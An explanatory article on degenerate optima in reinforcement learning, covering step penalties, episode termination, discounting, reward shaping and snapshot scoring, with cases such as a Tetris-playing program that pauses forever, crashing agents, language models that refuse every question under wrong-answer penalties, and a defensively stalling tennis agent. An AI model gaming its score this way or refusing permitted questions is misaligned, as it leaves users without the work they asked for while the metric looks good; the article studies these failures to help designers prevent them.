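# Degenerate optima from episode termination, penalties and snapshot scoring

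## What is a degenerate optimum?

A degenerate optimum is a behaviour that earns the best score available, overall or among similar behaviours, while doing little or none of the task the score's designer intended. A program that plays old Nintendo games pauses Tetris just before the next piece would end the game, and leaves it paused. An agent that pays a small penalty for every moment it keeps running can score higher by crashing at once, because the crash ends the run and stops the penalties. A simulated creature selected for jumping high can evolve into a tall tower that never leaves the ground, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues record in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. A language model that loses a point for each wrong answer can end up refusing every question, as Gao, Huang and colleagues found in *KARL* (2026).

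### The score and the task

All four systems pair a score with an optimizer. A score is a rule that turns behaviour into a number, and an optimizer is any procedure that searches for behaviour with a high number. The Nintendo program is a planner, which tries many sequences of button presses and keeps the one that looks best. Evolution, reinforcement learning and the search for a language model's most probable sentence are also optimizers. The intended task is separate from both the score and the optimizer, and much of it exists only in the designer's head.

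Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, explain how a policy's score can differ from how well it does the task. A performance metric ranks policies (rules for choosing actions) by giving each one a number. A perfect optimizer returns the top-ranked policy, so its result can be no better than the metric. Lehman and colleagues add that experimenters often overestimate how well a simple measure captures the success they want, and that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the intended result, just as a tower is easier to evolve than a leg that jumps.

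Researchers usually call such behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition in 2022, and *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) restates it. Under this definition, a proxy reward, the one the agent trains on, is unhackable relative to the true reward if raising the expected proxy total can never lower the expected true total.

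Degenerate optima overlap with reward hacking, but the two are not the same. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled a lagoon, kept hitting the same three targets, and scored on average 20 per cent above human players without finishing the course. The boat was constantly active, whereas degenerate optima such as pausing, crashing, standing still and saying "I don't know" take little effort by comparison. Some of these behaviours also arise when the best-scoring behaviour is exactly what the designer wants but training fails to reach it. "Hacking" is the wrong word in those cases, because the score has no loophole. Knox and colleagues dislike the term even for real loopholes, because they think it blames the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed score.

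### How behaviour gets its score

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes a state, its policy picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one scored run from start to end. The agent tries to maximize the expected total of the rewards in an episode, known as the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

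The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value.

Discounting alone can create a degenerate optimum. Suppose a goal worth 100 points is 500 steps away, each step carries a penalty of 0.1, and the agent can quit at the start for 0 points. Without discounting, the trip is worth 100 − 50 = 50 points. With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth only about 0.7 points at the start and the penalties add up to about 9.9, so the trip is worth roughly −9.3 and quitting is better. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out when they calculate how a driving reward function ranks behaviours, because they regard it as part of the solution method and not of the task. But nearly all the papers they examined use discounting during training, so the return an agent learns from may rank behaviours differently from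 the return its designer wrote down.

Termination occurs when an event in the task, such as a fall or a collision, ends the episode. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* models it as a move into a terminal state that yields no reward from then on. The rest of the return is then zero, so whether ending the episode is attractive depends on whether the agent would otherwise have collected more or less than zero.

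An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs. It copies them, changes the copies at random, and lets the better ones breed. Choosing which ones breed is called selection, and it depends on the score each design gets from a fitness function. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, a walking robot's fitness might be the distance it covers before it falls. Knox and colleagues treat fitness, return, utility and negative cost as closely related, since each puts a number on a whole run. Unlike return, fitness does not have to be a sum of rewards over time steps. The experimenter can compute it from anything in the run, including its final state or its highest point.

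The same terms apply when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning on scored answers. The model is the policy, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and one response is an episode. Gao and colleagues use factual questions with known answers. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and a scoring rule compares each one with the reference answer. The algorithm then makes responses that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

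The simplest scoring rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance. A three-way reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where the designer chooses the penalty λ.

### Three cases

The word "optimum" covers situations that call for different repairs. Take an invented warehouse robot that earns 10 points for delivering a parcel, loses 40 for dropping it, and scores 0 if it stays in its dock. If it delivers safely with probability p, a trip is worth 10p − 40(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. Staying in the dock is its do-nothing policy. That policy can be an optimum in three ways:

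- Case (a): the do-nothing policy is the true maximum of the score. The floor is so uneven that no controller could ever deliver more than 70 per cent of parcels safely.
- Case (b): the do-nothing policy is the best available only at the agent's present skill. The robot could learn to deliver 95 per cent safely, for 7.5 points a trip, but today it manages 60 per cent, for −10.
- Case (c): the do-nothing policy is not the maximum, but learning gets stuck there. The robot already delivers 95 per cent of light parcels and 40 per cent of heavy ones, and could profit by taking only the light ones, but training suppresses all trips before the robot learns to choose.

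In case (a), more training only makes the robot stay in its dock more reliably, so the designer has to change the score or the floor. In case (b), the score may be sensible, because a robot that drops four parcels in ten should stay put. That robot needs more practice. In case (c), the robot already has the skill, and the fault lies in the learning procedure.

Case (b) easily becomes case (c), because an agent that stands still gets no practice. Knox and colleagues discuss this as an objection to heavy collision penalties for self-driving cars. Under such a penalty, the algorithm may correctly learn that its current policy is too unsafe to drive, and then settle into what they call a "conservative local optimum of not moving". A local optimum is a behaviour that scores higher than any small variation of it, but lower than some quite different behaviour.

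They do not accept this as a reason for lenient penalties. Whether a given penalty makes the car stay still depends on how well it drives at that stage of training, and the definition of the task should not change with its skill. They would rather start from a decent policy, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it gradually to its true value. The published reward functions they checked penalise crashes far too lightly. Seven of the nine for which they could do the calculation scored a drive that crashes halfway to its destination above staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. A designer trying to avoid a motionless car can therefore easily end up rewarding reckless driving.

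The clearest argument for case (c) concerns refusals. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions a learner facing the three-way reward drifts towards refusing everything, even though the optimal policy still answers the questions it is likely enough to get right. In their setting, answering every question loses points on average, so refusing everything scores better than answering everything. This looks like case (b) if we compare only those two policies, but answering selectively scores better than either.

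Knox and colleagues propose a test for loopholes that helps tell the cases apart in practice. It compares the estimated return of a run that contains the bad behaviour with the estimated return of the same run after the smallest change that removes it. If the bad run scores higher, the score probably has a loophole, and case (a) may apply. If the corrected run scores higher, the score already favours the right behaviour, and the remaining question is whether the agent can currently carry it out.

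Reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning, gives a second clue. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) relies on a 1999 theorem about one form of shaping, in which the agent receives an extra reward of γφ(s′) − φ(s) whenever it moves from state s to state s′, where φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. By the theorem, this extra reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It can still help the agent find that policy faster, so it may help a robot in case (b) or (c), but it cannot help in case (a), where the optimum itself is the problem.

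The training curve is a poor way to detect a degenerate optimum. In the collapse that Che and colleagues analyse, the mean reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress on a plot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging measures of the real task separately from the training reward. For a model that may be ceasing to answer, the obvious measure is coverage, the share of questions it answers.

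### Three features of a score

Degenerate optima of this cheap kind tend to come from three features of scores.

One kind of degenerate optimum is to end the episode early to avoid further penalties. This requires a recurring penalty, usually a step penalty (a small negative reward at every time step), and some event that ends the episode. *DERAIL* (2020) contains about the smallest possible example, a task with three states in which the agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out or move to the third and finish. When every reward is −1, the agent does best by finishing early. The crashing agent ends its episode for the same reason. Early termination also has legitimate uses. As Dharna and colleagues explain, simulated walking robots are commonly reset once the torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and keeps the poor rewards for thrashing after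 a fall from being partly attributed to ten seconds of good walking before it.

Another is a penalty that an agent can avoid by doing nothing, even if the episode never ends. When collisions, wrong answers or lost games lower the score, an agent that attempts nothing is never penalized. The parked car, the refusing model and the paused Tetris game are all examples. So is a result that Lehman and colleagues report from GenProg, an evolutionary system for repairing faulty software. When its fitness function limited the processor time that a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

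The last is snapshot scoring, which measures a single moment. The tower did well because fitness was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test, and a tall body has that height from the start. A very short measurement window can cause a similar problem. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who tried to evolve a circuit that produces a steady oscillation and sampled its output for 2 milliseconds. Evolution produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The signals were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that the frequency fluctuated rapidly.

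These features can overlap in a single behaviour. Under a three-way reward, abstaining looks like inaction that avoids a penalty. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) instead treats abstaining as an exit, a terminal action that a model can take at any point in its reasoning to end the response and receive a fixed reward.

The feature also doesn't settle which case applies. Suppose reaching a goal adds 100 points, each step subtracts 1, and a crash on the first step ends the episode with a total of −1. If the goal is 150 steps away, reaching it gives a total of −50, so crashing is the true maximum, which is case (a). If the goal is 60 steps away, reaching it gives 40, and an agent that keeps crashing has either not learned the route or got stuck. Halving the length of each time step, with the same penalty per step, doubles the total penalty for the same 60-step journey. The total is then −20, which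 is again worse than crashing. The reward function, the discount factor, the termination conditions and the length of a time step all affect which case applies, and only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely described all four thoroughly.

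## Why does the sign of the reward decide whether an agent wants the episode to end?

Those sums count the time after an episode ends as zero, so an agent that would lose points by continuing scores higher by stopping, which is all that "wanting" the episode to end means here.

### The value of the end

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains what this zero means for a learning algorithm, which estimates the value of an action from two parts:

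value of an action = r + γ × value of the next state

The agent takes no actions and receives no rewards in a terminal state, so the algorithm has to set that state's value to zero. An action that ends the episode is therefore worth only its immediate reward r.

In the three-state task in *DERAIL*, every reward is −1 and the agent does best by finishing early. In a variant with the same states, moves and time limit, every reward is +1 and the agent does best by going back and forth until time runs out. In imitation learning, the sign of the reward can be an accident of the formula used to compute it. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, trace two opposite failures of imitation learners to the implicit reward of zero after an episode ends.

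### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds a constant c to every reward. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor below 1, each policy gains

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, this adds 100 points to every policy's return, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

In an episode of T steps, the constant adds only c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return, or cT without discounting. The agent's behaviour affects T, so the constant no longer adds the same amount to every policy's return. A positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked answers to textbook exercises, gives two examples for a positive constant: an agent would rather stay in a maze than leave it, and would prefer to win at tic-tac-toe in as many moves as possible.

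Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in an endless task, but it can still make that policy harder to learn. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) found that standard methods perform much worse after such a shift, and that subtracting the average reward removes the problem.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines rewards that an algorithm learns from preferences between pieces of behaviour. Adding a constant to the learned function does not change how well it fits the preference data, so the data cannot determine the constant's value. When episodes vary in length, this arbitrary constant can decide whether termination is desirable. One remedy is to continue each training episode past its end with endless transitions that have a reward of 0, which gives the learned rewards a fixed reference point.

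### A worked example

A hypothetical robot has to cross a building to a charging point. It earns 10 points for getting there, which takes 50 steps, and loses 0.1 points per step. If it gets lost, it wanders for 200 steps until time runs out. It can also drive into a wall at the start, which ends the episode with a total reward of −1. Rewards are not discounted.

A successful trip is worth 10 − 50 × 0.1 = 5 points, and a failed one is worth −200 × 0.1 = −20. If the robot succeeds with probability p, trying is worth

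5p − 20(1 − p) = 25p − 20

Crashing scores −1, so trying is better only if 25p − 20 is above −1, which requires a success probability p above 0.76. A robot that succeeds 60 per cent of the time loses 5 points per attempt on average, so it does better by hitting the wall. A fully competent robot would earn 5, so this is case (b) from the previous section, in which the bad behaviour is best only at the agent's present skill. A robot at the start of training almost never succeeds, so it loses nearly 20 points on average when it tries, compared with 1 when it crashes.

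Now replace the step penalty with a survival bonus of 0.1. Reaching the charger earns 10 + 5 = 15, while wandering for 200 steps earns 20. Of the three outcomes, wandering is now the best, so a robot that chooses among them never finishes. Here are the totals for several step rewards:

| Reward per step | Reach the charger (50 steps) | Wander (200 steps) | Crash at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −5 | −60 | −1 |
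| −0.1 | 5 | −20 | −1 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| +0.1 | 15 | 20 | −1 |

Reaching the charger is the best outcome as long as the step reward lies between −0.22 and about +0.067. Below that range, crashing gives the highest possible score, so even a perfect robot should crash. Above it, wandering scores higher than a direct trip. The sign of the step reward therefore doesn't determine the best outcome alone when the task also gives a reward at the end. For example, a step reward of +0.05 gives 12.5 for finishing and 10 for wandering, so the robot still finishes.

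With a bonus of 0.1 and a limit of 200 steps, a more capable robot could loiter for 150 steps and then set off, reaching the charger on the last step for a total of 30. If an evaluation counted only successes, this robot would score as well as one that went straight to the charger.

### When quitting pays

The general rule compares two quantities at each moment. Let X be the reward for ending the episode now, including the cost of any crash, and let C be the expected return from carrying on. Quitting is better when

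X > C

If ending the episode carries no penalty, X is 0 and the agent should quit whenever C is negative. Penalties it has already received don't affect this choice, because neither quitting nor continuing can undo them.

For the robot, call the goal reward G, the step penalty c, the length of a successful trip N, the length of a failed trip M and the cost of crashing K. Crashing at the start is better than trying when

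p < (cM − K)/(G + c(M − N))

With the original numbers, the threshold is 19/25, or 0.76. Raising the crash penalty from 1 to 10 lowers it to 0.4. Cutting the time limit from 200 steps to 100 lowers it to 0.6, because a failure then brings a smaller total penalty.

This threshold assumes that a lost robot has to wander until the episode ends. If it can recognise after 50 steps that it is lost and crash then, a failed attempt loses 5 + 1 = 6 points instead of 20. The expected score from trying is now 5p − 6(1 − p), or 11p − 6, which is better than crashing immediately once p exceeds about 0.45. The robot that succeeds 60 per cent of the time should therefore set out after all. C has to include the agent's option to quit later, because leaving it out overstates the advantage of quitting at once.

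Discounting can favor either crashing or continuing, because it shrinks both the distant reward for reaching the charger and the distant penalties that crashing would avoid. At γ = 0.99, a successful trip is worth about 2.2 points at the start and a failed one about −8.7, and the threshold for an immediate crash falls slightly, from 0.76 to 0.71. At γ = 0.95, the charger is so heavily discounted that a successful trip is worth about −1.04, which is worse than the −1 for crashing, so even a robot that never fails should crash. At γ = 0.9, crashing is never better than continuing, because an endless stream of 0.1 penalties adds up to only 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 point, the same as the crash penalty.

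A survival bonus of b per step, collected forever, gives a discounted return of b/(1 − γ). Suppose the robot receives a bonus of 0.1 per step, has no time limit, and stands one step from the charger. Finishing gives a return of 10.1. Staying forever gives 10 at γ = 0.99, so the robot finishes, but 100 at γ = 0.999, so it doesn't. A designer who raises the discount factor to make an agent more far-sighted can therefore also teach it to avoid finishing.

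### Extra rewards that cancel out

The extra rewards that designers add to guide learning can also lead an agent to avoid finishing. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

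The reward shaping theorem from the previous section rules out such loops. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* for the extra reward γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is called the potential. Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1), and the potential is 0 at the start and 3 at a point nearer the goal. Riding to that point adds 3 to the reward and riding back subtracts 3, so a full lap adds nothing, however many times the agent repeats it.

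The same cancellation happens over a whole run. The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses the same amount, with the same discount, when it leaves. Grześ writes out the sum for a run that starts in state s₀ and stops after N steps in state s_N:

shaped return = original return − φ(s₀) + γᴺφ(s_N)

φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, so no action can affect it. In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the final term shrinks towards zero as N grows. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

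In a task that ends, the final term does not vanish, and it depends on where and when the agent stops. Grześ gives an example in which an agent chooses between two terminal states from a state with a potential of 0. One terminal state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, it receives 990 for the worse state and about 110 for the better one.

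Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops fixes this. The last transition then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up, and the two endings are again worth 0 and 100. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final transition, but that fails because the states just before the end can have misleading potentials. When a run hits a time limit, the state where it stops also needs a potential of zero for that run, but it can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when an algorithm learns the potential function from data, the designer has to impose the zero explicitly.

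This result also explains the problem with a constant bonus. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that adding c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). That potential should drop to zero when the episode ends, but with a plain bonus it never does. To correct this, the final transition has to add c/(1 − γ) to the reward. For a bonus of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 10 points, exactly the discounted total the agent would have collected by taking the bonus for ever, so it gains nothing by staying longer. For a step penalty of 0.1, the same formula gives a final penalty of 10 points on every ending, including success, so the agent no longer avoids any penalties by crashing.

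Shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policy but does not guarantee that an agent will learn it. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a task in which an agent has to get a coffee, and breaking a decoration ends the episode in failure. With γ = 0.9 and terminal potentials of zero, the shaping gives 0.9 or 1.0 points for breaking a decoration. This doesn't make breakage optimal, because the shaping also gives 0.09 or 0.1 for each step of waiting, which adds up to the same total over time. But the reward for breakage arrives all at once, and an untrained agent may find it long before it completes the task. Müller and Kudenko warn of the same problem when designers shift a potential function to speed up learning. The shift can give all the terminal states large positive shaping rewards, so that the agent explores by ending the episode anywhere it can, or large negative ones, so that it avoids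 every ending, including the goal.

Setting terminal potentials to zero has another drawback. If only the goal gives a reward, every run that misses it then has the same return, whether it came close or never left the start. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives this as a reason to keep non-zero terminal potentials and accept that the best policy might change, in exchange for faster learning. That trade-off may be sensible when all the endings are harmless, but it is risky when one of them is a crash, since a crash site near the goal could have a high potential.

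### Death in idealised agents

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) apply the argument to AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer can run. The probabilities that AIXI's model gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than the usual 1. The paper interprets the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no more actions. If the total is 0.9, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying at that step.

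For an agent that maximizes its expected reward, dying in this sense is provably equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of zero. The expected-reward sum has no terms for observations that never come, so nobody has to write the zero into the agent's model.

Their main results concern an agent that already knows how its environment works. If rewards are bounded and never negative, this agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some action has a nonzero value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Both results follow because death has a value of 0, which is less than the alternatives when rewards are positive and more than the alternatives when they are negative. Subtracting 1 from rewards that lie between 0 and 1 is therefore enough to turn an agent that preserves itself into one that seeks death.

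Martin and colleagues call this change very unusual, because shifting or rescaling all the rewards normally doesn't change an agent's behaviour. It does here because the reward for death stays at 0 while the others move. A designer could restore the usual rule by making death an explicit state and shifting its reward with the rest. The theorem on death-seeking also requires every reward to be negative, so it doesn't cover the robot on its way to the charger, which receives a reward of 10 at the end. That robot has to use the quitting condition to weigh its chances instead.

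Negative rewards make death attractive only if dying stops them. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, designed a reward that is never positive and still favours survival. At each step the agent receives the logarithm of its probability of surviving that step, which is 0 when survival is certain and negative otherwise. The score averages these rewards over a fixed number of steps, so the agent cannot reduce the number of steps by dying, and it scores best by keeping its chances of survival high. Yoshida tested the reward on a small grid where the agent had to find an object that recharged its draining battery, and reports that the agent learned to survive.

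Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that agents that seek death could be useful, because such an agent might destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. Its designers would not have to specify a condition that triggers the shutdown. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. They also caution that agents people can build may behave differently from an agent that no computer can run.

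The proposal also depends on the agent knowing which actions are fatal. AIXI has to infer this from experience, which includes only the times it survived. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the risk of dying, along the course of action it actually follows, tends to zero even if the true risk does not. Each narrow escape makes the environment look safer. AIXI can still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, but in their example this is only because it never jumps.

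## Why do game-playing programs pause or stall rather than lose?

An agent can also score higher by delaying the end of an episode. If losing would lower its score and it can't find a way to win, it does best by putting off the loss for as long as the game allows. The Tetris program from the first section does this by pausing the game.

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes two programs that together play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System. Learnfun works out a score from a recording of a person playing, and playfun searches for button presses that raise that score. Neither program contains a neural network, and Murphy didn't write a penalty for losing into either.

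The paper appeared in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2013*, from a joke conference held at Carnegie Mellon University on 1 April. It carries a disclaimer that the work is "100% real", and Murphy published the source code and videos. Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* notes that the conference is known for spoof research but reports finding no source that calls this paper a prank. So the software is real, but the results are one person's observations of a few runs per game.

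### Learning a score from a recording

The console has 2,048 bytes of working memory, and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. Games store important facts at fixed places in this memory. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the current world and a third the current level. Murphy's programs read only the memory, not the picture or sound. He designed them on the assumption that winning always makes some number in memory go up.

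A single byte often isn't enough to track progress. Level 4 of world 1 leads to level 1 of world 2, so the level number falls even though the player has made progress. Learnfun therefore compares lists of bytes lexicographically, as people compare dates, by year first and by month only when the years are equal. With the world first and the level second, 2-1 ranks above 1-4.

To build an ordering, learnfun starts with an empty list and adds one byte at a time. A byte qualifies if, at the moments when the bytes already on the list are tied, it never goes down and goes up at least once. Learnfun picks at random among the bytes that qualify and stops when none are left.

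The program makes 50 orderings from the whole recording. Because some numbers rise steadily only in part of a game, it also makes three from each tenth of the recording and more from moments spaced evenly throughout. It weights each ordering by how much its value rises from the start of the recording to the end, and gives orderings that fall a weight of zero.

This procedure does not depend on what a byte means. The player's points can qualify, but so can a counter that goes up by one every frame (a sixtieth of a second), even when the program does nothing.

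Learnfun also cuts the recorded button presses into pieces of ten frames, which Murphy calls motifs, and counts how often each one occurs.

### Searching for button presses

Playfun runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. An emulator can save its exact state and return to it later, so playfun can try some button presses, read the resulting memory and go back. It keeps 40 long sequences of presses, or "futures", which it assembles from motifs. Each future lasts between 50 and 800 frames. The program then repeats the following steps:

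1. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a candidate for the next move, and adds random motifs if there are duplicates.
2. It plays each candidate, follows it with each of the 40 futures in turn, and compares the memory at the end with the memory at the start.
3. It commits to the candidate with the best results, counting only the futures that raised the score.
4. It drops the five worst futures, replaces seven more with altered copies of the best one, and extends the rest.

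Each sixth of a second of play can therefore require 1,600 simulated continuations. On a high-end desktop computer, an hour of searching produced about 16 seconds of play.

The longest futures cover about 13 seconds. They have to be long because the memory hardly changes when Mario dies. The numbers in it fall later, when the game sends him back to a checkpoint, and a program that doesn't look that far ahead can't avoid the death properly. This fall is the only reason playfun avoids dying.

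### The Tetris pause

In Tetris, the player arranges falling pieces into complete rows, which then disappear. The player can never win, and the game ends if the pile gets too high.

Playfun plays Tetris very badly. It first goes in and out of the menu for several seconds. It then stacks the pieces so poorly that Murphy rates its placement as worse than random, and it never completes a row. He suspects this is because the game gives a few points for each piece that lands, so the program gains by dropping pieces quickly. As the screen fills up, some of the futures it simulates reach the end of the game, and it plays slightly more sensibly. Just before the next piece would end the game, playfun pauses and never resumes.

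According to *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, NES Tetris ends in a loss only when a piece locks while overlapping a filled square. No piece can lock during a pause, so the score and other numbers in memory don't change. Pausing may even count as a small gain. Murphy says a pause in another game probably looks like modest progress because the byte that tracks the position in the music keeps advancing. The orderings that learnfun found for Tetris also appear to include frame counters.

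Suppose the orderings that follow the points have a total weight of 0.8, and those that follow a counter have a weight of 0.1. A future that pauses the game gains 0.1. A future that ends in defeat gains 0.1 from the counter but drops by 0.8 when the points reset, so playfun ignores it. If the search found a future that completed a row and survived, that future would gain 0.9, and playfun would choose it over the pause. These weights are invented, and Murphy doesn't report the actual scores at the pause, so this explanation is partly inference.

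Playfun could pause the game only because its motifs included the Start button. A player has to press Start to get through the menus, so the button was in the recording the motifs came from. Murphy considered banning it but didn't like the idea. With a ban, playfun would have lost instead of pausing.

When playfun pauses, every other move it can find loses. If there is no escape, pausing is the true maximum from that position, which is case (a). Over the whole game, pausing is case (b), the best behaviour only at the program's present skill, because a better player would clear rows and earn far more points. But even an excellent player will eventually reach a position it can't survive, and pausing would still score best there. To remove the incentive, a designer could let the player keep its points after a loss and give no credit for counters.

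### Stalling and dying in other games

Playfun doesn't always avoid losing. In level 1-3 of Super Mario Bros., it made Mario jump into the first easy pit. Murphy thinks this was the best future available, since dying set Mario back only one screen and the learned score didn't include lives.

Playfun showed both behaviours in a single run of Bubble Bobble, a game about a dinosaur that traps monsters in bubbles. It wasted the dinosaur's early lives, apparently because dying was a quick way back to the starting corner. On the last life, it began to pause when the situation looked bad. During one pause of about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, it kept replacing its worst futures every ten frames, which gave it about a hundred more rounds of search. It eventually found a good future, and the dinosaur killed three monsters in quick succession. This is also case (b), but here the stall helped the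 program escape. A stronger search would have found the move sooner, with less need to pause.

An earlier version of playfun got stuck because of its learning procedure, which fits case (c). Whenever the program seemed to be making progress, it gave more weight to the motif it had just used. Waiting usually raises a few counters, so the motif "press no buttons" kept gaining weight until all the futures consisted of waiting and the search had nothing better to compare it with. Murphy fixed this by capping the weights and keeping some futures completely random, without changing the score.

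It can be hard to tell whether the score or the search is causing a stall. In level 1-2, Mario would jump onto a ledge to collect coins, then stay in the dead end beside it until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computing time on this problem, mostly trying to improve the search. Then he found a bug in learnfun, which had been giving too much weight to orderings that already had high values at the start of the recording. After he corrected the weights, Mario took the coins, jumped back down and finished the level on the first attempt.

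### Defensive tennis

Agents that learn by trial and error can also stall. In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, Mohan (2025) trained a neural network to play simulated tennis. Each shot in the simulator wins the point, loses it or continues the rally, with probabilities that depend on the type of shot, the opponent's skill and how tired the players are. The simulator doesn't model the flight of the ball.

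The trained agent won 98.2 per cent of 500 test matches against an evenly matched opponent, and 49 of 50 against a stronger one. It won by playing defensively. About 94 per cent of its returns were simple blocks, and more than 60 per cent of its rally shots were defensive lobs. Mohan's rough figures for professionals are 20 to 30 per cent for blocks and 5 to 15 per cent for lobs.

The size of the penalty for losing a point is unlikely to be the main reason Mohan's agent relies on blocking. Mohan says the agent is punished heavily for losing a point and only moderately rewarded for winning one, but the reward function in the same paper doesn't fit this. The agent loses 1 for a lost point, or 0.8 after an aggressive shot, and gains 1 for a won point, plus possible bonuses of 0.3 to 0.8. An earlier version did deduct 5 for a lost point, and its agent used block returns 87 per cent of the time.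 Mohan reduced the penalty for that reason, but the final agent still blocks nearly every return.

The simulator's basic odds suggest another explanation:

| Rally shot | Wins point | Loses point | Rally continues | Points won if used for every shot | Share of agent's rally shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive lob | 6% | 5% | 89% | 55% | 60–63% |
| Neutral shot | 9% | 7% | 84% | 56% | 6–8% |
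| Aggressive shot | 16% | 15% | 69% | 52% | 29–32% |
| Approach to the net | 14% | 13% | 73% | 52% | 0.3–1% |

Lobs win a slightly larger share of points than aggressive shots, and this small advantage adds up over a match. The agent also receives a survival bonus of 0.05 for every shot that keeps a rally going. An agent that only lobs continues the average rally about eight times and collects 0.40 from this bonus, while one that only attacks continues it about twice and collects 0.11.

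Counting the rewards for winning and losing, including those for aggressive play, a point is worth about 0.50 to the lobber and 0.45 to the attacker. Without the survival bonus, the figures would be 0.09 and 0.34, so a bonus of 0.05 per shot is enough to make lobbing worth more than attacking. But these sums leave out tiredness, the other bonuses and discounting, which favours short points, so they don't prove that the survival bonus caused the defensive play. Mohan's comparisons can't settle the question because they vary the learning algorithm and the opponent, not the reward.

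If the goal is to win matches, this agent has no degenerate optimum, because it does what the designer asked. Mohan also wanted realistic tactics that might be useful in coaching. For that goal, the behaviour is probably close to case (a), since the simulated opponent never adapts to a predictable player and long rallies have almost no downside. A stronger agent in the same simulator would probably still defend. Mohan suggests using opponents that exploit predictable play and training partly on professional matches.

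An earlier version of the agent came closer to a true stall, with matches that often reached the 750-step limit in what Mohan calls "endless defensive loops". Mohan added a penalty for unfinished matches and a rule that decides them by sets, then games, then points. That rule could encourage a player who is ahead to stall until the limit, but the final agent's matches averaged about 550 steps.

A simpler learning algorithm produced an agent that used lobs for three-quarters of its shots and lost 99 of 100 matches. This looks like case (c), since a much better policy existed. But lobbing should win slightly more than half of all points under the published odds, so these losses are hard to explain unless the agent played in an earlier version of the simulator.

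Mohan also mentions, without giving results, that agents playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge often learn to avoid death instead of exploring for rewards. That would be case (b) or (c), because a player who could get past the dangers would score more by exploring.

### Standing still for a survival bonus

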